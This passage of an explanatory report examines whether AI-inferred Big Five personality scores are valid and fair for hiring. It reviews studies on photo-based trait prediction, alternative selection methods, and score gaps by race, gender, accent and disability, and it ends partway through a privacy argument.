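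The researchers then used the five estimates to predict pay in the first job after the MBA, separately for men and women. Extraversion, for example, was associated with higher pay, and openness with lower pay. They compared the fifth of graduates whose combination of traits was most associated with higher pay and the fifth whose combination was least associated with it. The pay gap between these groups was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. It fell to 4.3% and 4.7% after the researchers adjusted for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as blurriness and smiling.

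These gaps are large enough to matter to the graduates, but the pay figures are estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, estimates pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two consultants with the same title and experience in the same office of the same firm would get the same figure, even if one did much better work than the other. The study therefore shows only that the photo scores predict which first job a graduate got.

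Employers decide who gets those jobs, and they usually see the candidates' faces. If recruiters prefer people who look confident and sociable, and the algorithm gives such people high extraversion scores, the scores will predict pay even if those people work no better than anyone else. Controlling for attractiveness removes only one way a face can influence a recruiter. Guenzel and colleagues list genes, hormones and other people's perceptions as possible links between faces and personality, and they leave it to others to determine the mechanism. An employer that used the scores to hire could repeat earlier recruiters' preferences and mistake them for evidence of ability.

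Some other outcomes are less exposed to this problem. Pay growth over the next five years depends partly on how well people work, though also on what their bosses think of them. The gap in pay growth between the top and bottom fifths was 2.2% for men and 2.4% for women. But a higher conscientiousness score went with faster growth for men and slower growth for women. Women with high scores had started on higher pay, which may explain part of this. Still, if the score simply identified people who work harder, one would expect higher scores to go with faster growth for both men and women.

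Graduates with favourable photo scores also stayed longer in their first jobs, by 20% for men and 37% for women. Employers care about this because replacing people is expensive. It is also less obvious how the preferences of the recruiters who hired them would explain longer stays. But a longer stay doesn't necessarily mean better performance. High extraversion scores went with shorter stays and higher pay, perhaps because those graduates got better offers elsewhere.

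Success might also change the photograph, since people with good jobs can afford better portraits. The men looked 34 on average in their pictures and had finished their MBAs at about 30, so the pictures do seem to date from some years after graduation. For 273 people, Guenzel and colleagues also had a picture from the business school's directory, taken about eight years earlier on average, and its scores closely matched those from LinkedIn. That makes the better-portrait explanation less likely, but a stable score could still reflect how someone looks to recruiters.

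In the 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues add that people earn more when the traits inferred from their photos match what their occupation demands. This could be because the scores capture real personality, or because employers pay more to people who look the way they expect a salesperson or an analyst to look.

### What a convincing study would look like

The research by Stevenor and colleagues and by Liu included supervisors' ratings of only 99 people in total. A convincing study would need about 1,200 employees to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.08, or about 175 if the true correlation is 0.21.

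It would also have to be a predictive study of real applicants, using a fixed version of the software and hiring without regard to its scores. Supervisors shouldn't see the scores, since the scores might influence their ratings of employees. The researchers would also collect records that depend less on opinion, such as errors, sales or absences. Pay and promotion would be poor substitutes because they partly reflect what managers like.

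The researchers should also compare the software with cheaper ways to get the same information. If a questionnaire or a plain count of the applicant's words predicts performance as well as the software does, the employer has no reason to buy trait scores. If a conscientiousness score works because it measures conscientiousness, it should usually predict reliability at work better than the software's openness score.

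Large studies can test whether automated scores predict outcomes. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* describes models trained on 3,131 hand-coded application essays to detect seven personal qualities. The models' scores for 309,594 applicants improved predictions of who would graduate within six years. In hiring, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, compares automated interview scores with performance measures for 1,124 people in five organisations. The uncorrected correlations averaged 0.24, ranging from 0.20 for maintenance workers to 0.27 for call-centre staff. All but one of the researchers worked for HireVue, which sells the interviews. The software scored job skills such as problem solving, not the Big Five.

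Liff and colleagues also suggest having people who can't see the software's scores rate the same interviews. The employer would then learn whether the software predicts performance better or worse than the human judgement it copies. No study of automated Big Five scores published by late 2026 appears to combine real applicants, hidden scores and later performance at close to the necessary scale. A company that hires 1,200 people a year for similar jobs could run such a study with its own applicants. It would spend little beyond the cost of scoring, and would have to wait a year for the results.

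## Would a different target serve employers better?

Before an employer spends a year testing trait scores, it should consider whether its software ought to score something else. The smallest change is to keep the Big Five but use only the traits that suit the job. An employer could also ask about narrower traits, use a different model of personality, or drop traits and score the work itself.

### Traits that suit the job

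*Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups* (Wilmot and Ones, 2021) combined 15 meta-analyses covering 539 studies and 89,639 workers in nine occupational groups. Conscientiousness predicted performance in every group. The other traits predicted performance better where the work called for them. Agreeableness mattered more in healthcare, extraversion in sales and management, openness in professional jobs, and emotional stability in police, military, skilled and semi-skilled work.

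Experts were fairly good at guessing this pattern. In 77% of the groups, the two traits they rated as most relevant were also the two best predictors. But they tended to overrate the traits that other people notice. *How Personality and Occupation Interact* (Simpson and Wilmot, 2022) explains that the experts ranked agreeableness first for healthcare, emotional stability first for police and military work, and extraversion first for managers. Conscientiousness was the better predictor in each case. One possible reason is that disagreeable people rarely become nurses, so agreeableness does little to distinguish one nurse from another.

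Simpson and Wilmot recommend pairing conscientiousness with whichever other trait predicts best in the occupation, but the gain is likely to be small. If conscientiousness correlates 0.21 with performance and a second, unrelated trait correlates 0.15, the best combination of the two correlates √(0.21² + 0.15²), or 0.26. The chance that someone who scores in the top half on the test also performs in the top half then rises from about 57% to 58%.

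Occupations are also broad categories. Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, examined which features of a job make a trait matter. They collected between 55 and 105 correlations for each trait, each from a study of a single occupation. They then used ratings of each occupation from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, to predict the size of each correlation.

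Judge and Zapata found that all five traits predicted performance better in jobs with varied, loosely structured work and freedom to make decisions. In jobs with strict rules about what to do, people with different personalities behave much the same. Extraversion also predicted performance better in jobs that require social skills or involve competition or dealing with angry people, and openness did so in jobs that require creativity. Agreeableness was less of an advantage in competitive jobs. Judge and Zapata tested 40 links between a job feature and the strength of a trait's correlation with performance, and 24 were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance.

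In the least constrained jobs, the estimated correlation for extraversion rises from an average of 0.12 to 0.29, and for agreeableness from 0.11 to 0.31. These figures are a statistical model's predictions for jobs at one extreme, and they may be too high because the model fitted eight job features to as few as 55 correlations. They still suggest that a job title is a poor guide to which traits matter. Call-centre agents deal with angry people, which should make extraversion and emotional stability more useful. But if the company scripts and times every call, agents have little chance to use those traits.

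### Questions about behaviour at work

Questions about behaviour at work predict performance better than general questions do. The averages from Sackett and colleagues have already shown this for three of the traits, and it is also true of agreeableness and openness. The last column gives the bottom of the range that should contain the middle 80% of settings.

| Trait | General questions | Questions about work | Bottom of range, questions about work |
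|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With questions about work, the range no longer includes zero for any trait.

A developer can change the instructions, add "at work" to each statement, or rewrite the statements completely. In a complete rewrite, "I am tidy" might become "I leave my desk ready for the next shift". Changing the instructions is cheapest, but according to *Consequences of adding context in personality assessment* (2025), a research review, it tends to improve prediction least, and complete rewriting tends to improve it most. People also seem to like the rewritten statements best.

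The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes almost entirely from people who already had the job. *A matter of context* (Shaffer and Postlethwaite, 2012) is a meta-analysis comparing the two types of questionnaire. For conscientiousness, it included 117 samples of current employees and three of applicants. Employees who answer questions about work are describing their behaviour in the same job that their supervisors rate. Applicants have to describe a different job, or have no behaviour at work to describe if they have never worked. Questions about work may also make it easier to guess what the employer wants. Some of the advantage could therefore disappear in real hiring.

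Situational judgement tests avoid part of this problem. Candidates read a description of a situation at work and say what they would do, so people without experience can still answer. Developers can now write such tests to measure particular traits, according to the 2025 review.

### Facets and very high scores

A conscientiousness score combines tendencies that can have opposite effects. Judge and Zapata found that conscientiousness mattered less in jobs that require attention to detail, such as clerical work and inspection, although they had expected it to matter most there. When they separated the studies by facet, they found that dutifulness and orderliness predicted performance better as a job required more attention to detail, while striving for achievement predicted it worse. Ambitious people may find such work frustrating. An employer that hires inspectors on the total score would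 treat an orderly applicant and an ambitious one as equals, although the orderly one is probably the better choice.

In *Revisiting the nature and strength of the personality–job performance relations*, In-Sue Oh and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,190 employees to compare linear regression, which adds up weighted scores, with machine learning methods that can also learn curves and combinations of traits. The machine learning methods predicted performance slightly but consistently better than regression when they used facets, but not when they used only the five broad traits. According to a Temple University summary (2026), different facets predicted success in corporate and individual sales roles. The best formula for one sales job could therefore be wrong for another.

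Facet scores also contain more random error because they use fewer questions. If 12 questions about conscientiousness give a reliability of 0.85, four questions of the same quality give about 0.65. The real figure should be somewhat higher because questions about a single facet are more alike. Even so, an employer that wants 15 or 30 accurate scores needs a long test.

According to Temple University, the same study found that performance stopped improving at extremely high levels of conscientiousness. Earlier, *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2011) had noted that few studies had looked for a curved relationship between the trait and performance, and that their results were often inconclusive. In *Uncovering Curvilinear Relationships Between Conscientiousness and Job Performance*, Carter, Dalal and colleagues argue that the method of measurement affects whether researchers find one.

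If the levelling-off is real, an employer gains nothing by preferring someone at the 99th percentile to someone at the 90th. That preference may even do harm, since fakers are most common at the top of the list. The employer would do better to treat everyone above a certain score as equal and choose among them with an interview.

### Honesty and misconduct

*Personality and job performance* (Pletzer and Abrahams, 2025) reviews the evidence on three aspects of job performance: how well people do their main tasks, how much they help beyond their duties, and how often they harm the organisation, for example by stealing or bullying. Personality traits explained misconduct best, helpfulness second, and performance on main tasks least. HEXACO, the six-trait model that adds honesty-humility, explained more of the variation in performance than the Big Five did.

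The extra trait, honesty-humility, is most useful for predicting misconduct. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues) found that it had the strongest relationship with misconduct, followed by conscientiousness and agreeableness. A second meta-analysis, *Comparing domain-and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model with workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, 2019), found that one facet of honesty-humility, fairness (unwillingness to cheat and steal), explained almost as much of the variation in misconduct as all six traits together. A shop that mainly worries about theft could therefore replace the full test with a few questions about fairness.

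But people who would steal from an employer have good reason to say they wouldn't. Studies often rely on employees to report their own misconduct because much of it goes undetected, and a frank person will admit to both a dishonest streak and the occasional theft. This could make the questionnaire look more accurate than it would be with applicants. Software that scores interviews is unlikely to solve the problem. In the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, trained observers' ratings of people's honesty-humility correlated at only 0.22 with those people's ratings of themselves.

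### Signs and samples

All these alternatives still rely on what psychologists call signs, characteristics that someone has judged relevant to the job. A sample is a piece of the work itself, or something close to it. For a call centre, an extraversion score is a sign, and a practice call with an angry customer is a sample. A question such as "Tell me about a time when you calmed someone down" is a less direct sample.

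Samples predict performance better than personality traits do, on average. Sackett and colleagues report correlations with performance of 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for work sample tests, with structured interviews slightly higher than either. In about nine settings out of ten, a work sample test should have a correlation above 0.21, the average for conscientiousness. An applicant who fails can also practise handling calls more easily than she can change her personality. However, the employer has to analyse the job and build the test, which costs more than buying a standard questionnaire.

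In *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, Hough and Oswald say that a measure predicts well when its content matches the outcome, whatever its format, so they think this comparison is partly misguided. A structured interview can measure traits too, and it may do well because its questions come from an analysis of the job. They cite research in which tests of interpersonal judgement predicted performance at medical schools that emphasised patient care, but not at schools that emphasised basic science. A conscientiousness test might predict missed deadlines quite well and look weak only because researchers compare it with a vague overall rating.

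Not all the evidence supports this. Hough and Oswald also report a meta-analysis in which matching narrow mental abilities to job tasks made no substantial difference. They suspect that supervisors' ratings were too crude to reveal one. That may be true, but the same reasoning could explain away any failure to find the expected pattern. An employer can test the idea by choosing an outcome it cares about, such as absences or complaints, and recording it separately.

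### Scoring competencies from interviews

Automated interviews can move closer to samples by scoring job competencies, the combinations of skills, knowledge and habits that a job requires. The HireVue study by Liff and colleagues covers 15 competencies, including adaptability, composure and problem solving. One of them, dependability, closely resembles conscientiousness.

The team began with recorded answers from real applicants. For each competency, it chose questions that asked about relevant behaviour, such as how the applicant had adapted to a big change in a project. Thirty trained raters scored the answers against descriptions of weak, average and strong behaviour, with at least two raters for each answer. The team then trained the models to predict the raters' average scores from the transcript, without using the voice or face.

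The software's scores correlated 0.66 on average with the raters' scores, much higher than the 0.40 for personality in the study by Hickman and colleagues. When applicants took another interview covering the same competency, about six weeks later on average, their two scores correlated 0.72. Before correction, the software's scores correlated 0.24 on average with performance, compared with 0.17 for conscientiousness questionnaires in the meta-analysis by Watrin and colleagues.

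That comparison is only rough because the outcomes differed. Performance at the call centre meant customers' answers to a three-question survey, while for the maintenance workers it meant a supervisor's rating on a three-point scale after three months. A company that sells the product also has an interest in good results, so independent replication would be valuable.

The separate competency scores are more doubtful than their average. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, so someone in the top half on one would have about a 70% chance of being in the top half on another. Communication scores were even less distinct, correlating at 0.74 on average with scores for the other competencies. Liff and colleagues accept that the interview method probably contributes to this overlap by affecting all the scores. The tests against performance also used each person's average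 score. An employer therefore has some reason to trust the average, but much less reason to reject someone for a low "composure" score.

### Training on performance ratings

A developer could also skip traits and competencies and train the model on employees' performance ratings, so that it learns to predict the outcome the employer wants. The model could pick up useful signs that no psychologist had thought of, and it wouldn't have to measure parts of a trait that don't matter in the job.

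Employers have done something similar for decades with biographical questionnaires, which ask about past experiences and achievements. Experts can decide in advance which answers earn points, or researchers can assign points according to how well people who gave each answer later performed. Sackett and colleagues report an average correlation with job performance of 0.22 for the experts' method and 0.38 for the data-driven one. But Hough and Oswald point out that the two methods do about equally well when scores are compared with the specific kind of performance they were meant to predict. Much of the data-driven method's advantage may therefore come from matching the scoring to the outcome being measured, which experts can also do if they know what that outcome is.

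The drawback is that a model trained on ratings learns the supervisors' errors. With enough data, random errors largely cancel out, but shared preferences don't. Suppose that ratings correlate 0.6 with real performance and 0.4 with talkativeness, and that talkativeness has nothing to do with performance. Suppose also that conscientiousness correlates 0.30 with real performance and isn't related to talkativeness. A model that can measure both characteristics perfectly will give most of the weight to talkativeness:

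| | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with real performance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness alone | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The trained model appears more than twice as good but is actually less than half as good. Testing it on new employees wouldn't reveal the problem if the same supervisors rated them. American hospitals made the same mistake when they used the cost of care as a measure of patients' need for it. The model can learn supervisors' prejudice against a group in the same way, even if its data doesn't include group membership.

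An employer can reduce the risk by using several raters and more objective records. It would still need ratings for hundreds of people in similar jobs, and would have them only for people it had hired. When the job changes, the old ratings become a poor guide. Hough and Oswald also warn of "black-box empiricism", in which a system predicts an outcome without anyone understanding why. If such a system stops working, the employer may not know what to fix.

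### What the Big Five still offer

The strongest argument for keeping the Big Five is that researchers and test suppliers define the traits the same way. An employer can compare two conscientiousness questionnaires with each other and with hundreds of earlier studies. A competency called "drive for results" may mean something different at each company that sells a test of it, and the seller may own most of the evidence. The Big Five lose this advantage if the software's score doesn't measure the trait.

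Shared definitions also help employers hire for new jobs. A company creating a role has no performance ratings to train on, but it can list what the role demands and look up how well each trait predicts performance in jobs with similar demands. The evidence that a trait predicts performance is strongest for conscientiousness. In *Personality, capability, and context*, a review of 43 studies, Alnafisah (2026) also found that conscientiousness was the most consistent predictor, while the value of the other traits depended more on the setting.

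Personality tests are most useful when applicants have no relevant experience. A bank can't test school leavers on processing mortgages if it plans to teach them after hiring, so work samples and job knowledge tests are of little use. A model trained on experienced workers' answers may not suit beginners either. Structured interviews and biographical questionnaires can still work if they ask about school, sport or family responsibilities. But Sackett and colleagues could not tell from the research whether these methods predict performance as well for beginners as for experienced applicants, so their higher average validity may not apply to a first job.

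## Which groups of applicants could automated trait scores disadvantage?

On average, Black applicants score well below White applicants on work samples and job knowledge tests, which predict performance better than personality questionnaires do. The two groups score almost the same on personality questionnaires. This is a strong argument for personality tests, but it doesn't necessarily apply to software that infers traits from speech, faces or text.

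### Gaps and biases

A difference between two groups' average scores doesn't prove that a measure is biased. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) use height as an example in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness*. A tape measure that shows men to be taller than women on average is working correctly, and adjusting it to show equal heights would make it wrong. They define bias as systematic error that affects groups differently, which tests of measurement invariance are designed to detect.

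A measure can also be biased without producing a gap between groups' average scores. Suppose applicants who speak English as a second language are 0.3 standard deviations more conscientious than native speakers, but a model scores them that much too low because they use fewer long words. The two groups' average scores will be equal, so an employer that compares only averages won't notice the bias. But a second-language applicant will score lower than a native speaker who is slightly less conscientious.

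Differences in the spread of scores can also disadvantage a group. If a model finds fewer usable cues in one group's speech, its estimates for that group may cluster around the average. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first and 0.7 in the second. If 20% of the first group pass a cut-off, only about 11% of the second will pass it.

### Race and the four-fifths ratio

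American employers commonly check for adverse impact with the four-fifths ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. A ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The table uses the average differences between White and Black test takers that Sackett and colleagues report, in standard deviations. A positive number means White test takers score higher on average. The last two columns assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread and that 20% of the higher-scoring group pass the cut-off.

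| Selection method | White–Black difference | Pass rate of lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.07 | 18.1% | 0.90 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | 19.2% | 0.96 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 17.6% | 0.88 |
| Openness | 0.10 | 17.3% | 0.87 |
| Extraversion | 0.16 | 15.8% | 0.79 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 14.2% | 0.71 |
| Work sample test | 0.67 | 6.5% | 0.33 |
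| Cognitive ability test | 0.79 | 5.1% | 0.26 |

For extraversion, a cut-off that 20% of White applicants pass is 0.84 standard deviations above the White average and 1.00 above the Black average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 15.8% of Black applicants pass, so the ratio of pass rates is 0.79. An assessment can therefore fail the four-fifths test even if most psychologists would call the gap between groups small. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. With the same gap, it is 0.87 if half the higher-scoring group pass and 0.71 if only 5% do.

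Chance can easily produce or hide a shortfall of this size. An employer would need about 650 applicants in each group for a difference between 20% and 15.8% to be statistically significant.

The cognitive test has a much larger effect, letting through about a quarter as many Black applicants as White ones. Adding a personality test helps less than one might expect. If an employer gives cognitive ability and conscientiousness equal weight, and the two correlate at 0.1, the gap in the total is:

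(0.79 − 0.07) / √(2 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.49

The ratio rises from 0.26 to 0.46, still far below 0.80. Personality tests reduce adverse impact mainly when they replace a test with a large gap.

These figures are averages from the United States, and some come from people who weren't applying for a job. They also describe questionnaire scores, and a model that infers extraversion from an interview could produce a larger or smaller gap, depending on the recording, the transcript and the labels it was trained on.

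### Accents and transcription

Software that scores what applicants say usually has to transcribe it first. The standard measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software drops, adds or gets wrong divided by the number spoken. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers* (2020) reports that five leading systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White ones.

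Newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English, or 52 extra errors in a 200-word answer. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

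Those averages include some weak systems, so an employer using the best one would probably see smaller gaps. But a newer system can be much worse for some speakers. In one set of recordings, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points from one system to the next.

Different features of a dialect cause different speech recognition errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly affected that word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same systems made fewer errors overall, but the effects of these two features didn't consistently shrink.

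The best direct test found little sign that speech recognition errors distort trait scores. In *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024) used two samples of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed each interview once by hand and with four automatic methods, then trained scoring models on the different transcripts. The commercial services showed significant bias in nearly all comparisons by second language, race and gender. However, the interview scores showed no meaningful bias as a result, either in their averages or in how well they matched human ratings.

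One likely reason is that such models add up many small cues from hundreds of words, so a few dozen scattered errors change the total very little. A language model that scores answers by their meaning might handle a garbled sentence differently, perhaps scoring it as a sign of carelessness. A supplier can check this by scoring both automatic and corrected transcripts of the same interviews.

Transcription errors can also affect human reviewers. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) describes an experiment in which viewers rated speakers lower when the subtitles contained errors. Ratings fell by the same amount whether or not the speaker had a standard American accent. But applicants with non-standard accents get faulty subtitles more often, so reviewers would mark them down more often.

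### Gender and the labels

If raters give women higher scores than men for similar behaviour, a model can match the ratings better by rewarding words, tones of voice or expressions that women use more often.

*Beyond traditional interviews*, the study of 710 mock video interviews, found that its models often amplified gender differences in favour of women. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* gives figures for a similar set of interviews, scored from transcripts. The table shows how many standard deviations women's average was above men's.

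| Source of the score | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Observers | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

Women scored higher than men on extraversion, and the gap was three times as large in observers' ratings as in self-reports. It was larger still in the trained model's scores. If 20% of women pass, about 17% of men pass on self-reports, but only 10% do on the trained model's scores. The four-fifths ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.50. The study also cites earlier research in which men and women hardly differed in extraversion, so the larger gap probably doesn't measure the trait more accurately. It could reflect raters' expectations, or women may have come across as livelier in these interviews than they usually are.

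The trained model's wider gap in conscientiousness comes from its scores being closer together than the observers' ratings. A model that predicts imperfectly tends to give scores close to the average. The standard deviation of its conscientiousness scores was only 0.26 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.42 for the observers' ratings. The gap between women and men was about the same in points, 0.18 for the model and 0.20 for the observers, but it moved men further down the model's ranking because the scores were less spread out. The study's significance tests compared ratings in points and found no significant increase for this trait. An employer that selects the top 20% would still see a large difference between the shares of women and men selected.

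GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had smaller gaps than the trained model on both traits. They weren't trained on these observers' ratings, though their general training text also contains stereotypes. Both models are old, and a current model could have different gaps.

The software's extraversion scores were also less biased by attractiveness than observers' ratings were. Observers' ratings correlated at 0.25 with how attractive other raters found the person, while the models' scores correlated at 0.10 to 0.13, about the same as self-reports. The models used only transcripts, so they had no information about how applicants looked. Age made little difference to any of the scores.

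Automated scores don't always favour women. Booth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with mock interviews in which automated scores for professional, social and communication skills were substantially higher for men. The researchers suspected that gender stereotypes had influenced the human ratings used to train the model. In *Effects of Candidate Gender and Qualification on Hiring Recommendations*, Martínez-Moreno, Elgorriaga and colleagues (2024) found that people who rated recorded interviews valued warmth and cooperation more in women, but treated assertiveness and similar qualities as crucial for men. A model trained on such ratings could penalise forceful women and gentle men, even if women and men had equal average scores.

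Facial analysis adds another possible source of error. Booth and colleagues point out that facial recognition software tends to be less accurate for Black people than for White people. The extraversion scores in the 2022 video study by Hickman, Bosch and colleagues depended partly on the face, so software that often missed a Black applicant's smile could lower her score. Scoring only the transcript avoids this risk and is usually only slightly less accurate.

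### Autism, ADHD and dyslexia

Trait scores could disadvantage some disabled applicants because their conditions overlap with the traits themselves. Many autistic people find small talk tiring and would honestly describe themselves as reserved. ADHD involves difficulty with organisation and attention, which lowers conscientiousness scores. Even a questionnaire that measures these tendencies accurately can screen out a large share of people with either condition.

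For the doctoral thesis *Fairness and bias in algorithmic recruitment tools*, Hilliard (2024) studied 146 neurotypical people and 420 people with ADHD, autism, dyslexia or a combination of these. Participants imagined they were applying for a job and completed a personality questionnaire and a commercial test in which they chose between pictures. A model trained on other people's choices predicted participants' questionnaire scores from the pictures they chose. Few of the 1,833 people in the training sample had reported any of the three conditions, and only three had reported autism alone.

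The model was about as accurate for neurodivergent people as for neurotypical people. Its scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.70 for neurodivergent people and 0.61 for neurotypical people on extraversion, and at 0.52 and 0.55 on openness. Part of the difference on extraversion arises because neurodivergent people's scores were more spread out, which raises a correlation. Still, this is good evidence that a model can stay accurate for groups that were rare in its training data. Hilliard concludes that well-trained algorithms can generalize to neurodivergent people without causing biased outcomes.

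The pass rates are less reassuring. The table shows the four-fifths ratio for neurodivergent people compared with neurotypical people, assuming everyone who scores above the median passes.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Picture test |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Achievement | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Agreeableness | 0.83 | 0.71 |

On the picture test, 77% of neurotypical people but only 41% of neurodivergent people scored above the median for emotional stability. For extraversion, autistic people passed at 0.64 times the rate of people without autism on the questionnaire and 0.68 times on the picture test. Hilliard suggests that these may be real personality differences, because both tests generally show the same pattern. That is plausible, but the model was trained to reproduce the questionnaire, so the two would also agree if the questionnaire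 were biased. The gap was clearly wider on the picture test for achievement and agreeableness. Her conclusion therefore holds better for the model's accuracy than for who would pass.

A real difference in a trait may matter very little for the job but still exclude many applicants. The neurodivergent group's average for emotional stability on the questionnaire was 0.97 standard deviations lower than the neurotypical group's. Emotional stability correlates with job performance at 0.09, so if that relationship is the same for everyone, the predicted difference in performance is 0.97 × 0.09 = 0.09 standard deviations. With the higher correlation of 0.23 for questions about work, it is 0.22. But if an employer sets a cut-off that 20% of neurotypical people pass, and both groups' scores follow bell curves, about 7% of neurodivergent people will pass, a rate about two-thirds lower.

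Replacing a questionnaire with a picture test doesn't necessarily help neurodivergent applicants. Autistic participants found the picture test less compatible with how they think than the questionnaire, and some said they struggled to interpret its facial expressions. Dyslexic participants rated the two formats about equally.

Video interviews may disadvantage autistic applicants more than either test. Hilliard cites research in which people watching videos formed less favourable first impressions of autistic adults than of neurotypical adults. The impressions improved when viewers learned that the person was autistic. Raters who produce labels for a scoring model normally don't know this, so the model could reproduce their unfavourable first impressions. Hilliard's own study used neither voices nor faces, so its results can't rule this out.

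### Depression, anxiety, speech and facial differences

The questionnaire itself can disadvantage applicants with a history of depression or anxiety. Two of the three facets of neuroticism in the BFI-2 are anxiety and depression. Someone who is ill will probably score low on emotional stability, and someone who has recovered may still score low if she answers with her worst months in mind. Removing a few badly worded questions wouldn't solve this, because worry and low mood are central to the trait.

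Speech and facial differences raise a different problem because they may be unrelated to personality. An outgoing applicant who stutters may speak more slowly and give shorter answers. Facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease can make a sociable person's face less expressive. Models like those in the 2022 video study, which gave higher extraversion scores for fast speech, long answers and varied smiles, would score these applicants as more introverted.

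Booth and colleagues use a speech impediment as an example of how information can get lost between a speaker and the person or system interpreting them. The Pulitzer Center's reporting project *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) raises the same concern about transcription. Both give good reason to investigate, but neither measures how much such applicants are disadvantaged. Hilliard's study didn't cover depression, anxiety or facial differences.

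Employers are unlikely to learn the size of the problem from their own records. A company with 2,000 applicants may have only a handful who stutter, far too few for a meaningful four-fifths ratio, and their speech will differ from person to person. Many applicants won't disclose a disability, and they have some reason not to. Hilliard cites a field experiment with more than 6,000 accounting jobs in which applications that mentioned autism or a spinal cord injury drew about 25% less interest from employers. An employer can avoid making applicants choose between disclosing a disability and getting a bad score by offering everyone a written or live alternative without asking for a reason.

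### What it costs to remove a gap

The simplest way to remove a gap is to subtract each group's average from its members' scores. Mathematically, this costs very little. If two groups are equally large and their averages are d standard deviations apart, the adjusted scores correlate with the original ones at:

1 / √(1 + d²/4)

This is 0.98 for a gap of 0.44 and 0.90 for a gap of 0.97. If the original scores correlate with performance at 0.21, and the gap between groups predicts performance as well as differences within them do, the adjustment would lower that correlation to about 0.205 for the smaller gap and 0.19 for the larger one. If the gap came entirely from bias, the adjustment would make the scores more accurate.

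However, this method uses each applicant's group membership, which American law generally doesn't allow in hiring decisions. Booth and colleagues note that the same restriction prevents developers from correcting facial analysis for skin colour. They also describe a simulation of college admissions in which an algorithm that used applicants' race could admit more Black students while meeting the same targets for grades. Ignoring group membership can therefore make selection less equal and less accurate. Hilliard also finds that computer scientists' methods for reducing bias can conflict with equal opportunity law and with good practice in psychology.

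Developers can instead remove the features that differ most between groups, but this may reduce accuracy more. Suppose a model uses speaking speed, which correlates with the trait at 0.3, and word choice, which correlates with it at 0.4. If the two are uncorrelated, the best combination correlates with the trait at √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. If speaking speed also differs between native and second-language speakers, removing it narrows the gap between their scores but reduces the correlation to 0.4, because the model also loses information about trait differences within each group.

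An apparent loss of accuracy can be misleading, since developers usually measure accuracy against the raters' labels. If raters unfairly marked down slow speakers, removing speaking speed from the model will make its scores agree less with the raters but reflect the trait more accurately. Better labels avoid some of this conflict. Booth and colleagues recommend training the raters, using a diverse panel and monitoring the quality of their ratings.

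Large gaps between groups aren't inevitable. Liff and colleagues, whose models scored job competencies from transcripts, report no subgroup difference worse than −0.14 standard deviations. If 20% of the higher-scoring group passed the cut-off, a difference of that size would put the lower-scoring group's pass rate at about 0.82 times the higher-scoring group's, just above the four-fifths threshold.

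Employers can sometimes drop a predictor and lose little accuracy. On older estimates, removing the cognitive test from a combination of six selection methods reduced the combination's correlation with job performance from 0.66 to 0.46. With the revised figures from Sackett and colleagues, it falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. An employer would usually lose even less by dropping emotional stability, because it predicts performance so weakly. Without evidence that the trait matters in the particular job, the employer has little reason to keep a score that so many disabled applicants would fail.

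## Is it acceptable to judge applicants by inferred personality if the scores are accurate?

Suppose a supplier's software analyzes an interview and gives each applicant the trait scores that someone who had worked with her for years would give. The scores don't change from run to run and aren't biased against any group. Conscientiousness would still correlate only about 0.21 with job performance, so many low scorers would have done the job well. But the scores would measure the trait accurately, so any remaining objection would have to be moral.

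### Privacy

The call-centre applicant describes a difficult customer, and the software correctly infers from her voice that she worries a great deal. The privacy objection runs:

1. People are entitled to decide how much of their inner lives they reveal to strangers.
2. The software reveals something that the applicant did not choose to tell.
3. She agreed to the interview only because refusing would have cost her the chance of a job, so her agreement isn't real permission.
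4. Therefore the employer wrongs her by inferring the trait.

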